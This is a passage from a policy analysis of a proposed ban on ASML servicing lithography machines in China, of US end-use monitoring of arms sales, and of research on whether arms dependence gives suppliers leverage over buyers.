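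The smaller figures refer to immersion machines. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington research group, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 of them from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, excluding machines at foreign-owned factories in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, about 270 of these are NXT:1980i machines, which can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation that the industry adopted in 2018 and 2019. *Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous lithography veteran @lithos_graphein, puts the number in operation at about 350.

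The dates explain much of the remaining gap. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate of at least 340 machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. That would put fewer than 170 immersion machines in China when Shen gave his figure of 1,400, or at most about an eighth of his total. The share is approximate because Shen may have included foreign-owned factories. His total is also out of date, because Chinese companies have bought many more machines since then.

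None of these counts establishes how many machines are working. CTS counted imports, and Tom's Hardware notes that nobody can reconstruct its yearly numbers from ASML's accounts. The numbers are at least plausible, because they are below ASML's worldwide sales. CTS estimates that China bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, when ASML sold 129 and 131 immersion machines worldwide.

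### The claim that factories would degrade within 12 to 18 months

IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) states that Chinese factories would face "degrading yields within 12–18 months" without ASML's maintenance, but names no source. The CNAS report comes closest to being the origin. According to TrendForce, it cites unnamed sources who expected China's immersion machines to degrade sharply within a year without ASML's routine maintenance. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* went further, warning that advanced machines might become inoperable the next year under a Dutch ban.

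These forecasts may all come from the same few people in the industry. CNAS's six-month interval between service visits would fit the forecasts, because a machine would miss two or three visits in 12 to 18 months. But no one has published a test in which a factory ran immersion machines without ASML for that long.

The IO+ forecast also concerns *yield*, the share of usable chips on a wafer, rather than whether the machine runs. A machine with worsening overlay might no longer be good enough for a 7-nanometre chip but could still print the simpler chips used in cars and household goods. A factory could move its best machines to the advanced production lines and its worst to the others, much as air forces cannibalise aircraft. In the endurance model, the minimum acceptable condition is much higher for AI chips than for car chips, so a machine without servicing would become unfit for making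 AI chips sooner.

Yield matters particularly for China's advanced chips because it is already low. Chinese factories without EUV machines have to expose the same layer several times on immersion machines. Insiders cited by Hindustan Times estimate that only about 40 percent of the resulting chips are usable, compared with the usual 80 percent. A factory at 40 percent needs twice as many wafers as one at 80 percent to make the same number of good chips. If missed servicing reduced its yield to 20 percent, it would need four times as many and have fewer good machines to print them on.

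China's stock of machines is a reason to doubt the forecast. Even if half of the 343 machines stopped working, China would still have about as many as at the end of 2023, the year Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made on older ASML machines. The comparison is crude because worn machines are less useful than new ones and memory-chip makers own many of the machines. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. Unused machines would also be a source of parts.

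Some Chinese factories already do part of this work without ASML. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, they have bought wafer stages, optical parts and sensors on secondary markets, some from machines dismantled abroad. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install and calibrate the parts. This evidence doesn't show how long the factories could maintain a whole fleet this way.

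TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025), however, relays a report in The National Interest, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese engineers damaged an ASML machine while taking it apart and had to ask the company for help. The sourcing is weak, and one failure would prove little even if the report were true. Still, it is plausible that engineers found an immersion machine harder to reassemble than to dismantle.

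China's own machines are unlikely to replace ASML's within 18 months. In July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines and expected to produce about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The Daily Upside's *Can China Replace Lithography Powerhouse ASML?* names the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. If it met both targets, its 25 machines would equal about 7 percent of the immersion machines that CTS estimates Chinese companies have imported.

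The analysts quoted in CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* doubt that a delivered machine will soon be reliable. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said it was very difficult to keep such machines running commercially around the clock for a year. William Beavington of the investment bank Jefferies noted that earlier reports of Chinese progress in immersion lithography had proved false.

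On this evidence, a complete service ban would probably reduce China's output of advanced chips within a year or two, because these chips need the most precise machines and already have poor yields. There is much weaker evidence that a ban would stop production, or that it would have much effect on simpler chips. An owner cut off from support may work much harder to keep its equipment running, as the CIA's mistaken forecast about Iran's F-14s showed.

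### Whether a ban would slow China or teach it

FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill, calls immersion lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China’s AI supply chain", according to IO+. Brian Mast, another supporter and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without immersion lithography tools China could not make its own advanced chips and probably would not be able to for years.

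Supporters also reply to the warning that a ban would encourage Chinese toolmakers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, expects Beijing to use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market whatever the West does. If he is right, continued service would not prevent Chinese competition, and would support the production of AI chips in the meantime.

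The ban on EUV machines gives his side some evidence. In Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, credits the ban with keeping China 10 to 15 years behind the West. He has a commercial interest in playing down Chinese rivals, but also in opposing export controls, so his admission that this one works deserves some weight.

The precedent has an important limit, however, because China had no EUV machines to take apart but has hundreds of immersion machines and many local people who can maintain them. @lithos_graphein argues that Washington has not considered what would happen to those machines once ASML stopped servicing them. According to Hindustan Times, he expects that Aishengna would probably take them over, hire ASML's local staff, dismantle the machines and study their data. A ban could then give a Chinese competitor the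 people and working examples it lacks.

Another argument against the ban is that it would push Chinese chipmakers towards domestic machines, which improve fastest when large chipmakers such as SMIC use them. Beavington expects Chinese factories to keep buying ASML's machines as long as they can, because the machines are much better. A factory that can get ASML's machines and engineers has little reason to risk its output on an unproven domestic machine. Triolo said that forcing ASML to withdraw its engineers would give the Chinese effort "a huge shot in the arm". Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, has made a similar argument against the bill, though his company would also lose money if it passed.

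Evidence from other chipmaking equipment partly supports these critics. The broker Bernstein estimates that domestic suppliers met 21 percent of China's demand for chipmaking equipment in 2025, up from 16 percent the year before. The domestic share reached 31 percent in dry etching, which removes material from the wafer, and 27 percent in deposition, which adds it. American companies are strong in both, and Washington has restricted their exports. But Beijing was already subsidising domestic equipment for other reasons, so the controls are only one cause of the rise.

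Supporters and critics of a ban disagree partly about timing. Supporters expect AI chips to matter so much in the next few years that temporarily reducing China's supply would be worth a stronger Chinese industry later. Critics expect the reduction to be small and the stronger Chinese industry to last. The short-term loss to China and its long-term gain could both be real. In that case, a ban would use up the West's leverage for a benefit that lasts only until Chinese machines are good enough.

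A licence system would keep more of that leverage than a ban would. Washington could allow service at factories that make car chips, refuse it at those that make AI chips, and threaten to refuse more. ASML's engineers would probably also still see how Chinese factories use the machines. But the threat gives the factories a reason to stockpile parts, and they have known about it since April 2026.

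IO+ reports that Dassen expected a full servicing ban to cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. On 2025 revenue, that would be €4.6–4.9 billion, far above the usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for ASML's service revenue in China, so his figure probably includes lost sales of new machines. Figures for China's share of ASML's sales also differ depending on whether they include servicing. In 2025, China accounted for 33 percent of sales of new machines but 29.1 percent of total sales, which include servicing. ASML expects China's share of total sales to be about 20 percent in 2026.

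China could also retaliate. According to IO+, decrees that Beijing issued in 2026 let it heavily punish a foreign firm that abandons a contract because another country's sanctions require it. ASML could therefore break Chinese law if it obeyed an American refusal to license a repair. Analysts also expect Beijing to further limit exports of critical raw materials. Retaliation would fall partly on the Netherlands and the rest of Europe, even though Washington would make the decision to withdraw service.

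### Pressure on the Netherlands

ASML can withhold service from a Chinese factory, and the Dutch government can require it to do so. But the United States can also put pressure on the Netherlands, because the American content in ASML's machines can bring them under US export rules. Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen* points out that under the MATCH Act Washington could block a sale that the Dutch government had approved.

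The Netherlands can currently regain control of a licensing decision by adopting rules similar to American ones, as it did in 2024, when it took over the licensing of two immersion models from the United States. The MATCH Act would make that harder, because it would require Dutch rules to have the same practical effect as American ones by a fixed date.

The bill as introduced in the House would also have extended American jurisdiction to foreign products with any controlled American content, and to those containing a chip presumed to have been made with American technology. Almost every complex machine contains such a chip. Officials could control the machines directly or restrict what foreign makers may do with essential American components. Restrictions on components might force ASML to choose between its American suppliers and its Chinese customers.

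The Dutch government opposes the bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing in November 2026 that the aim was to stop it from passing. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that the United States was "not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. He rejected the softened terms on servicing in December, according to Trading Center, and said that if the bill passed, the government would consider how to resist its application.

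Other European governments have supported the Dutch, so the bill may reduce the cooperation that Washington's controls depend on. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the dispute as a rift in the Western alliance, which the newspaper has an obvious interest in doing. But it also quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, who said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

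The Netherlands has some leverage, since American chipmakers also need ASML's machines and engineers. On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten said his cabinet had written to Congress about the bill. A reporter asked whether the Netherlands would use ASML's position to put pressure on the United States. According to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*, Jetten would not say, but he ruled nothing out and said the country had to be prepared for everything.

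## End-use monitoring of arms sales

A seller that wants to cut off a buyer for misusing equipment first has to learn of the misuse. The United States tries to detect misuse through end-use monitoring. The checks turn up many problems, but Washington has seldom punished buyers for them.

### The legal basis

Congress made monitoring compulsory in 1996 by amending the Arms Export Control Act. The programme has to provide "reasonable assurance" that buyers keep to the conditions of the transfer, but only "to the extent practicable", so the law has never required inspectors to inspect everything. Since November 1999, every new government agreement to sell or lease weapons has had to state that the United States may verify credible reports of unauthorised use. Monitoring continues even if the buyer passes the weapon on to someone else, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

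The buyer's promises on purpose, transfer and security differ in strictness. Under the manual of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), a buyer may not give a weapon to anyone other than its own officers, employees and agents. The promise about purpose is looser, because the Act does not define terms such as internal security and legitimate self-defence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* explained in 2012 that the president or Congress has to decide what these terms mean in each case.

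### Golden Sentry

The Defense Department runs Golden Sentry, the monitoring programme for government sales, through security cooperation officers at US embassies, who also manage arms transfers to the host country. Their checks are either routine or enhanced.

*Routine checks* apply to all equipment that the US government transfers to another government. Each quarter, an officer must observe at least one item, or group of items, in each country. The department provides no money for this, so officers do it during other duties and may use any information at hand. Officers in Greece said they may complete a check after seeing American equipment in a military parade, according to GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025).

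*Enhanced checks* apply to 19 types of sensitive item, including certain missiles and night-vision devices. Officers have to inventory every item by serial number soon after it arrives, then see each one again every year and inspect the buyer's storage sites. One officer told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if one was broken, examined the missile for tampering.

Routine checks are unlikely to find a diversion. Officials told GAO that, in one country, the database lists more than 480,000 items under routine monitoring and the embassy has a single funded post for all end-use checks. If the buyer had secretly given away 1 percent of those items and an officer picked four items a year at random from the list, the chance of picking at least one missing item in a given year would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 percent. Checking a whole group of items would improve the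 odds. But officers do not pick at random, and any equipment they happen to see is equipment the buyer still has.

GAO's audit of excess equipment, published in December 2025, shows that officers can make the required checks and still know little about what has become of the equipment. The audit covered weapons that US forces no longer need and that Washington sells cheaply or gives away. Deliveries since 2019 have been worth more than $900 million. GAO examined five of the largest recipients: Colombia, Greece, Israel, Morocco and the Philippines. Officers made nearly all the required quarterly checks there between 2020 and 2024, except in Colombia and the Philippines in some years. But for every excess item GAO sampled, they had left blank the database field that shows whether an item is in use, under repair, scrapped or expended in combat. The rules require them to fill it in only for items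 under enhanced checks. DSCA agreed to have officers note when excess items have been expended, lost or transferred, but considered it too expensive to change the software to identify such items automatically.

### Blue Lantern

The State Department checks commercial sales through its Blue Lantern programme, which began in 1990. Every export the department licenses under the arms regulations is subject to these checks, according to CustomsMobile's *End-use monitoring*. Officials check only a few and use a watch list of about 295,000 entities to help choose them. They may check that a foreign company exists and that its order is genuine before the department grants a licence, or visit the buyer after delivery.

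The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the latest annual figures in *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. Earlier figures come from the firm's *Defense export checks find continued problems* and *Defense export end-use checks continue to find problems*, and from Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*.

| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Cases closed | Unfavourable |
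|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | More than 40% |
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 67 (30%) |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 123 (36%) |
| 2025 | More than 390 | More than 350 | 27% |

A check can have an unfavourable result even if the buyer did not divert weapons. In 2025 the most common reason was that a foreign party refused to cooperate, in 55 of the roughly 95 unfavourable cases. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods. In 2024 they found only four unauthorised transfers. Officials deliberately choose suspicious transactions to check, so the rate of unfavourable results is probably much higher among checks than among all licences.

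The fall in the unfavourable share from 36 to 27 percent is hard to interpret. Buyers may have become more careful, or officials may have chosen less suspicious cases when they increased the number of checks by about a third. Regional rates vary even more. In South and Central Asia the unfavourable share rose from 17 to 50 percent, but officials began only about 16 checks there in 2025.

The programme is also small compared with the trade. The value of commercial sales authorised by the State Department rose by 13 percent in fiscal year 2025, to $226.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That is about $580 million for each check. Outsiders have trouble monitoring these sales themselves, because the department typically does not publish its notifications to Congress of commercial sales.

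### GAO's audit of September 2025

Between June 2024 and August 2025, GAO examined what happens after officials discover a possible violation in a government-to-government transfer, covering incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. Its staff analysed DSCA's list of potential violations, interviewed officers at ten US posts, visited five countries and studied 12 selected incidents closely. Those 12 were not a representative sample, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

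By February 2025 DSCA was tracking 158 incidents. The State Department, which is responsible for investigating them, kept no systematic list, and DSCA's list left out at least three incidents that other sources had reported.

| What DSCA's list shows | Open | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some information on status or findings | 20 | 62 | 82 |
| No such information | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Total | 53 | 105 | 158 |

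Of the 105 closed cases, 62 had some information, but 30 of those had no clear finding. That left 32 in which a reader could tell what the State Department had concluded. The department had received 23 of the 53 open cases more than three years earlier.

The State Department had not told officers which incidents to report, and its officials disagreed about whether a hole in a storage site's fence was worth reporting. It had no required steps or deadlines for investigations, and its manual did not make any office responsible for them. One official had not investigated a report that an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile, although the list gave the missile's serial number and marked the case closed. Another did not remember a report, still open after five years, that a terrorist organisation had received a US military vehicle.

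US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries in GAO's sample while the incidents there were under investigation. One of the 12 incidents turned out not to be a violation, and many of the sales would probably have gone ahead anyway. But the State Department could document its findings or actions in only two of the 12 incidents, so the officials who approved the other sales had little information to rely on.

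The department agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including written guidance on what to report and how to investigate. GAO lists all six as open, meaning it has not yet confirmed any action on them.

### Ukraine and Israel

Monitoring is hardest during a war, when officials most want to know where the weapons are. The US embassy in Kyiv closed after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and American officers could not inventory sensitive weapons bound for Ukraine, even in neighbouring countries, until July. They had resumed limited checks inside Ukraine by October.

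Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps delinquent tracking of over $1B in high-tech weapons* (2024) reported the Pentagon inspector general's finding that, as of June 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine, or 59 percent of their total value. These weapons had not been counted on time, but they were not necessarily missing. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that by May 2024 the overdue share had fallen to 12 percent, worth $200 million, although the total value had grown to $2.61 billion.

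The improvement came largely from letting Ukraine count its own weapons. The Pentagon changed its rules in December 2022 to accept buyers' own inventories in war zones, and Ukrainian forces began sending quarterly reports. These let American officers remove weapons reported as fired, lost or destroyed from the overdue list without anyone seeing them. Many had probably been gone since 2022 but stayed on the list because Ukrainian forces did not at first record the serial numbers of the Javelin and Stinger missiles they fired.

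Ukraine also made errors in the new reports, listing 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended that it later found on hand. Weapons that other countries had passed to Ukraine were a bigger gap, since the American database had no inventory data for 30 percent of the sensitive items among them. The Pentagon and the State Department had no agreed way of telling their own officers about these transfers.

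The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) found a similar decline there. By November 2024, the Pentagon had tracking records for only 44 percent of sensitive items in Israel, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Lost Full Oversight of Some Sensitive Arms in Israel*. The Dayton Daily News reports that the 44 percent applies to items available for inspection, so the share of all items may have been lower. Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions, and warned that adversaries could obtain the weapons and study them (Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025)). The Jerusalem Post reports that officials had largely complied with the rules before October 2023, although a rate of 69 percent would have left almost a third of the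 items without current records.

### A missing missile, step by step

Suppose an allied army buys 200 shoulder-fired missiles from the US government, and shortly after an inspection its commanders quietly give three to a friendly militia.

1. *Discovery.* At the next annual inventory, up to a year later, an American officer compares serial numbers and finds three missing. Somebody might notice sooner. Of the incidents on DSCA's list, 12 came to light through news reports or social media, 15 because the buyer reported them and two through intelligence.
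2. *Report.* The officer has to tell the State Department, DSCA and the regional US military command immediately, but may question the army first. In 17 of the 158 incidents, the State Department learned more than a month after DSCA did.
3. *Investigation.* State Department officials consult the embassy, intelligence staff and lawyers. If the army fired the missiles in training, the fault is in its records. If thieves took them from a badly guarded store, the army has broken its promise on security. A gift to a militia breaks the promise on transfer.
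4. *Decision.* An under secretary of state decides whether the violation is "substantial", which can depend on the quantity or on the gravity of the consequences. Three missiles are a small quantity, but a militia could use one to shoot down an airliner.
5. *Notice to Congress.* The department has to report any confirmed unauthorised transfer immediately, and any substantial violation as soon as it learns that one may have occurred. In practice, officials told GAO, they usually wait for confirmation. One case took 30 weeks, so Congress might hear about the missiles some 19 months after the army gave them away.
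6. *Consequence.* The army might only have to explain itself and improve its storage. Washington could also pause aid or suspend deliveries. If the president or Congress formally finds a substantial violation, the country loses its eligibility for American arms, but the president can let cash sales and existing deliveries continue by certifying that stopping them would seriously harm US security. Congress can override that certificate with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

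The militia still has the missiles at the end of this process, and they still work. If the army had given away trucks instead, which usually receive only routine checks, the process might never have started.

### Detecting and enforcing

Serial-number inventories can detect the loss of sensitive weapons. In one country, an officer doing an inventory found that night-vision devices were missing. Inventories probably also deter individual soldiers from stealing, because their own army may punish them if a count reveals the loss, but no published study measures this effect.

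Checks are less likely to deter a government. A government considering breaking its promises weighs the chance of discovery, the chance that discovery leads to a penalty, and how severe the penalty would be. Annual inventories make discovery likely for the most sensitive items, but they are still a weak deterrent if a penalty almost never follows.

Monitoring can inform later sales, but it is most useful when officials act before delivery, because inspections after delivery cannot keep a weapon out of the wrong hands. After an unfavourable Blue Lantern check, the State Department may deny a licence, remove a company from it or add the company to the watch list. For government sales, embassy staff have to assess whether a buyer can protect and properly use what it requests, but they often have no record of how earlier incidents ended.

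Checks cannot stop a buyer from using a weapon, and Golden Sentry is poor at detecting misuse. GAO found in 2022 that the programme's checks were not designed to show whether buyers used weapons for authorised purposes. An officer who counts rifles in a store cannot tell how soldiers have used them. Vague sale terms make misuse harder to identify. In one incident, DSCA reported that a buyer might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes, but the State Department decided there was no violation because the sale agreement had not clearly limited the aircraft's use.

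In 2024 the Biden administration required assessments of whether countries at war were using American arms in line with international humanitarian law. In May it told Congress that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had not done so in some instances, though wartime conditions made it hard to attribute particular cases. The Trump administration scrapped the policy in February 2025, according to The Intercept's *The State Department Isn't Telling Congress When U.S. Weapons Fall* (2025).

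Detection does not always lead to enforcement at the Commerce Department either. The department's internal auditor found that staff sometimes opened no investigative lead after an unfavourable export check (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). These checks matter for proposals to verify the location of AI chips.

### How often a finding has led to a penalty

According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the president nor Congress formally found that a buyer had committed a substantial violation between the Arms Export Control Act's passage in 1976 and March 2012. From January 2019 to February 2025, the State Department told Congress about three violations and judged none of them substantial. One was a failure to secure weapons. The other two occurred in the same country and involved an adversarial armed group operating American vehicles. Neither source covers the period between March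 2012 and January 2019.

The United States has more often taken lesser steps without a formal finding.

| Buyer and conduct | US response | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, intervention in East Timor, 1975 | No new sales offers; deliveries of earlier orders continued | Until July 1976 |
| Israel, operations in Lebanon, 1978 and 1979 | Told Congress of possible violations; suspended nothing | – |
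| Israel, strike on an Iraqi reactor, 1981 | Suspended delivery of 14 F-16s and two F-15s | About two months |
| Argentina, occupation of the Falklands, 1982 | Suspended deliveries of older orders | About five months |
| Israel, use of cluster bombs in Lebanon, 1982 | Banned new exports of cluster bombs | Until November 1988 |

Congress went further against Turkey, imposing an embargo after the 1974 intervention in Cyprus. All of these responses came before either monitoring programme existed, and they concerned publicly visible military action that Washington could learn about without inspectors. Inspectors are useful for finding hidden violations, which a government can more easily ignore without public embarrassment.

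GAO documented one recent case in which a violation led to a material penalty. After confirming an unauthorised transfer, the State Department paused security assistance to the country involved and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. In another case, the department confirmed that a buyer had moved American fighter jets to unapproved bases, and the only response GAO describes is a letter to the buyer. Poor records may hide other penalties, so one material penalty in 158 cases is a minimum.

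### Why sellers hold back

Officials have good reason to avoid a formal finding of substantial violation, because it would stop credits, sales and deliveries together, which might harm the United States more than the violation did. The president also rarely needs a finding to cut off a buyer. The law lets the United States cancel or suspend a government sale in "unusual or compelling circumstances" if the national interest requires it, and lets the secretary of state revoke a commercial licence without notice. A buyer's compliance therefore does not by itself determine whether the United States keeps supplying it.

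Officials also want to protect the relationship with the buyer. A Defense Department official told GAO that officers might not report poorly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting it. The same officers handle the buyer's purchases and depend on its cooperation to get into its bases. Severe penalties could also reduce what the United States learns from buyers. Ukraine's own reports cleared most of the overdue inventories, and a buyer that expected to lose its supplies over a missing missile would have less reason to admit the loss. This is a good reason to be lenient about honest mistakes, but not about a government deliberately passing weapons on.

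Sellers also have a commercial motive. In 2020 senior US officials asked to give excess vessels to a different country than originally planned, partly to make that country more likely to buy American equipment later. John Lindsay-Poland, who coordinates the campaign group Stop U.S. Arms to Mexico, told The Intercept that GAO's findings reflect a willingness to "sell things and not bother". He campaigns against such sales, but recent policy gives his view some support. In April 2025 President Trump ordered changes to speed up foreign arms sales. By October his administration had shortened the list of weapons that buyers may obtain only through the government, according to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*. More equipment can now go through commercial sales, where the State Department checks only a few hundred licences a year.

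## Whether dependence has changed buyers' policies

A seller that rarely punishes buyers for misusing weapons may still hope they will follow its wishes on larger matters, because they know it could stop supplying them. US officials have long defended arms sales this way. Cyrus Vance, who became secretary of state in 1977, said the sales gave the US "leverage and influence" with the governments that received the weapons. The power to stop equipment is not enough to support that claim.

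### The argument for supplier leverage

The argument that dependence gives a seller leverage has four premises:

1. The seller can stop the equipment, either by remote disablement or by withdrawing support.
2. The buyer would lose more from this than from conceding.
3. The buyer cannot replace the equipment, or the support for it, before the loss becomes serious.
4. The buyer believes that the seller would act, although acting would also cost the seller something.

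Much of the reasoning about dependence goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany had gained influence over the small countries of south-eastern Europe by trading with them. Hirschman argued that the power to interrupt trade gives a state influence over any partner that would find the trade hard to replace. Germany took a large share of these countries' exports, but each accounted for only a small share of German trade, so a break would have hurt them far more than Germany.

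Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Where money, data or goods pass through a few hubs, a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The F-35's global pool of parts and ASML's monopoly on EUV machines are chokepoints. The theory explains why a buyer may have no alternative supplier, but the buyer still has to decide whether to give in.

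That decision can be written as a simple condition. Let p be the buyer's estimate of the chance that the seller will act, L the loss it would suffer until it has found a replacement, and C the cost of conceding. The buyer should concede if

p·L > C

A buyer's loss from a cut-off, L, depends on how long its existing equipment stays useful. If that is E months, a replacement takes T months, and the buyer loses ℓ for each month without equipment, then L = ℓ·(T − E). If the replacement arrives before the equipment fails, L is zero and the threat has no force. Suppose the buyer loses 10 units a month, a replacement takes 36 months, and the existing equipment lasts 12. The loss is then 240, and a buyer that puts the chance of a cut-off at one half should concede anything it values at less than 120. If it stockpiles another year's worth of parts, that threshold falls to 60.

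The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) lists five factors, mostly from a 1988 book by Christian Catrina, that fit these terms. A buyer that sees a severe and imminent threat has a high ℓ. Having its own arms industry, a variety of existing suppliers or access to new ones reduces T, while being able to make parts and do repairs raises E. Money affects several of these at once, because a government that relies on American grants may not be able to afford another country's weapons.

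A buyer that concedes to a threat loses more than the policy it gives up. *Compellent* threats aim to make a state change what it is doing, whereas deterrent threats aim to keep it from starting. *Militarized Compellent Threats* reviews several reasons why states resist compellent threats. Two are that giving in may invite further demands and that it humiliates the government. A buyer may therefore refuse a small demand that it would have met if nobody had threatened it.

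The condition also leaves out the possibility that a buyer refuses, waits to see whether the seller acts, and concedes later. If the seller withdraws support slowly and the equipment keeps working for months, the buyer can find out whether the threat is serious with little harm. Waiting does much more harm if the equipment stops at once or the buyer is at war.

### The seller's condition

A cut-off costs the seller lost revenue, a weaker ally, perhaps the use of bases, and the trust of other customers. Call this K. In return the seller may obtain the concession, worth G, with probability q, and it gains a reputation for carrying out its threats, worth R. It should act if

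q·G + R > K

The buyer's p is its estimate of how likely this is to hold, so the two conditions affect each other. If everyone can see that meeting a demand would badly hurt the buyer, a cut-off is unlikely to produce the concession, so q is low. The seller then has less reason to act, and the buyer has less reason to fear a cut-off. Threats are least credible for the demands that matter most to the buyer, unless the seller cares about its reputation or wants the equipment stopped for its own sake.

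A close ally that depends heavily on one supplier often has something the supplier needs, and it may also be able to raise K by complaining. Spindel (2023) calls this "loyalty coercion" in *Arms for influence?*. A junior partner says, publicly or privately, that its patron is abandoning it, and the patron supplies more weapons to keep its other allies' confidence.

Spindel's main evidence is Taiwan in the 1970s, when Washington was seeking better relations with mainland China. US officials said privately that they did not want to keep arming Taiwan, and Taiwan needed the United States far more than the United States needed Taiwan. But Taiwanese leaders kept reminding Washington of their loyalty and telling it that European allies were watching. The United States let Taiwan build F-5E fighters in 1972 and supplied F-104s in 1975. US arms sales to Taiwan rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to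 $209 million in 1980. Pakistan made similar complaints but mostly failed, because it was courting China at the same time. The Taiwanese case shows that a state that is far more dependent than its supplier does not always give way, though two cases cannot show how often this happens.

### What the statistical studies found

In *Arms as Influence*, Sislin (1994) collected 191 cases from 1950 to 1992 in which the United States tried to influence a recipient through arms transfers. He classed each attempt as a success or a failure and tested 16 possible explanations for the outcome, including features of the recipient, the supplier and the attempt itself. He used logit analysis, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of success when the others stay the same.

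Attempts were more likely to succeed when the United States supplied more of the recipient's arms, as Hirschman's reasoning would predict. They also succeeded more often when the recipient had a civilian government, when Washington wanted to change the recipient's foreign policy, when it used promises or rewards, and in the first half of the Cold War, when the United States was generally more powerful.

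The finding that rewards succeed more often than threats weakens the case for using cut-offs to gain influence. A reward does not humiliate the buyer, and it usually leaves the seller better off than a break in relations would. However, officials may offer rewards to governments that already lean towards agreement and threaten the stubborn ones, which would explain some of the difference in success.

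*US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (Sullivan, Tessman and Li, 2011) examines whether governments that received more American military aid cooperated more with the United States. It compares three theories. The usual view is that aid buys influence, so cooperation should rise with it. The "lonely superpower" view is that governments that depend on Washington may defy it to avoid looking like its puppets. The "reverse leverage" view is that the amount of aid reflects how much the United States needs the recipient, for bases, oil or intelligence, so the recipient can take the money and ignore American wishes.

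The researchers measured cooperation from records of events between governments, and controlled for how similar each government's preferences already were to Washington's. Because aid and cooperation may affect each other, they estimated both relationships together. They also used Heckman selection models, which first estimate which countries Washington chooses to aid and then correct the results for that choice.

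From 1990 to 2004, more US military aid went with significantly less cooperation, with limited exceptions. Governments that received military aid cooperated less than those that received none, according to Sullivan's own summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?* Some recipients became more cooperative as their aid increased, but formal allies were less likely than other recipients to do so. Washington did not use aid to reward cooperation or punish its absence. Cooperative governments tended to receive less aid in later years, and governments that became less cooperative often received more. The pattern fits reverse leverage best.

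This is good evidence that supplying a government does not by itself make it cooperative. It is weaker evidence about the effect of threats. The dollar value of aid is a poor measure of dependence, because a country that receives little aid may still depend entirely on American parts. If Washington seldom cut aid to punish defiance in those years, the data also contain few tests of how governments respond to a credible threat.

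Later work has relied more on cases than on statistics. The *2022 Arms Sales Risk Index* by the Cato Institute, a critic of arms sales, concludes from three short case studies that such sales produce little leverage. *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, studies several arms cut-offs to Iraq between 1958 and 1982 and to Pakistan between 1947 and 1981. It argues that a buyer's response depends on whether it has another viable source of weapons and whether it believes its patron is invested in its security. Together, these two factors produce four responses: giving in, bargaining, holding out, and changing suppliers. A buyer with another source can use it as a bargaining threat or actually switch to it, and outsiders may struggle to tell which it is doing.

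### Six cases compared

| Case | What Washington wanted | What it withheld | How the buyer responded | Did it get what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 1975–78 | A settlement in Cyprus that suited the Cypriot government | Arms and spare parts | Halted work at most US-staffed bases | No |
| Pakistan, after 1990 | No nuclear weapons | Aid and arms, including 28 F-16s | Relied more on China and kept its programme | No |
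| Indonesia, after 1999 | Peacekeepers in East Timor, then trials of those responsible for the violence | Military ties and arms | Let the peacekeepers in, and later bought Russian fighters | Yes on peacekeepers, no on trials |
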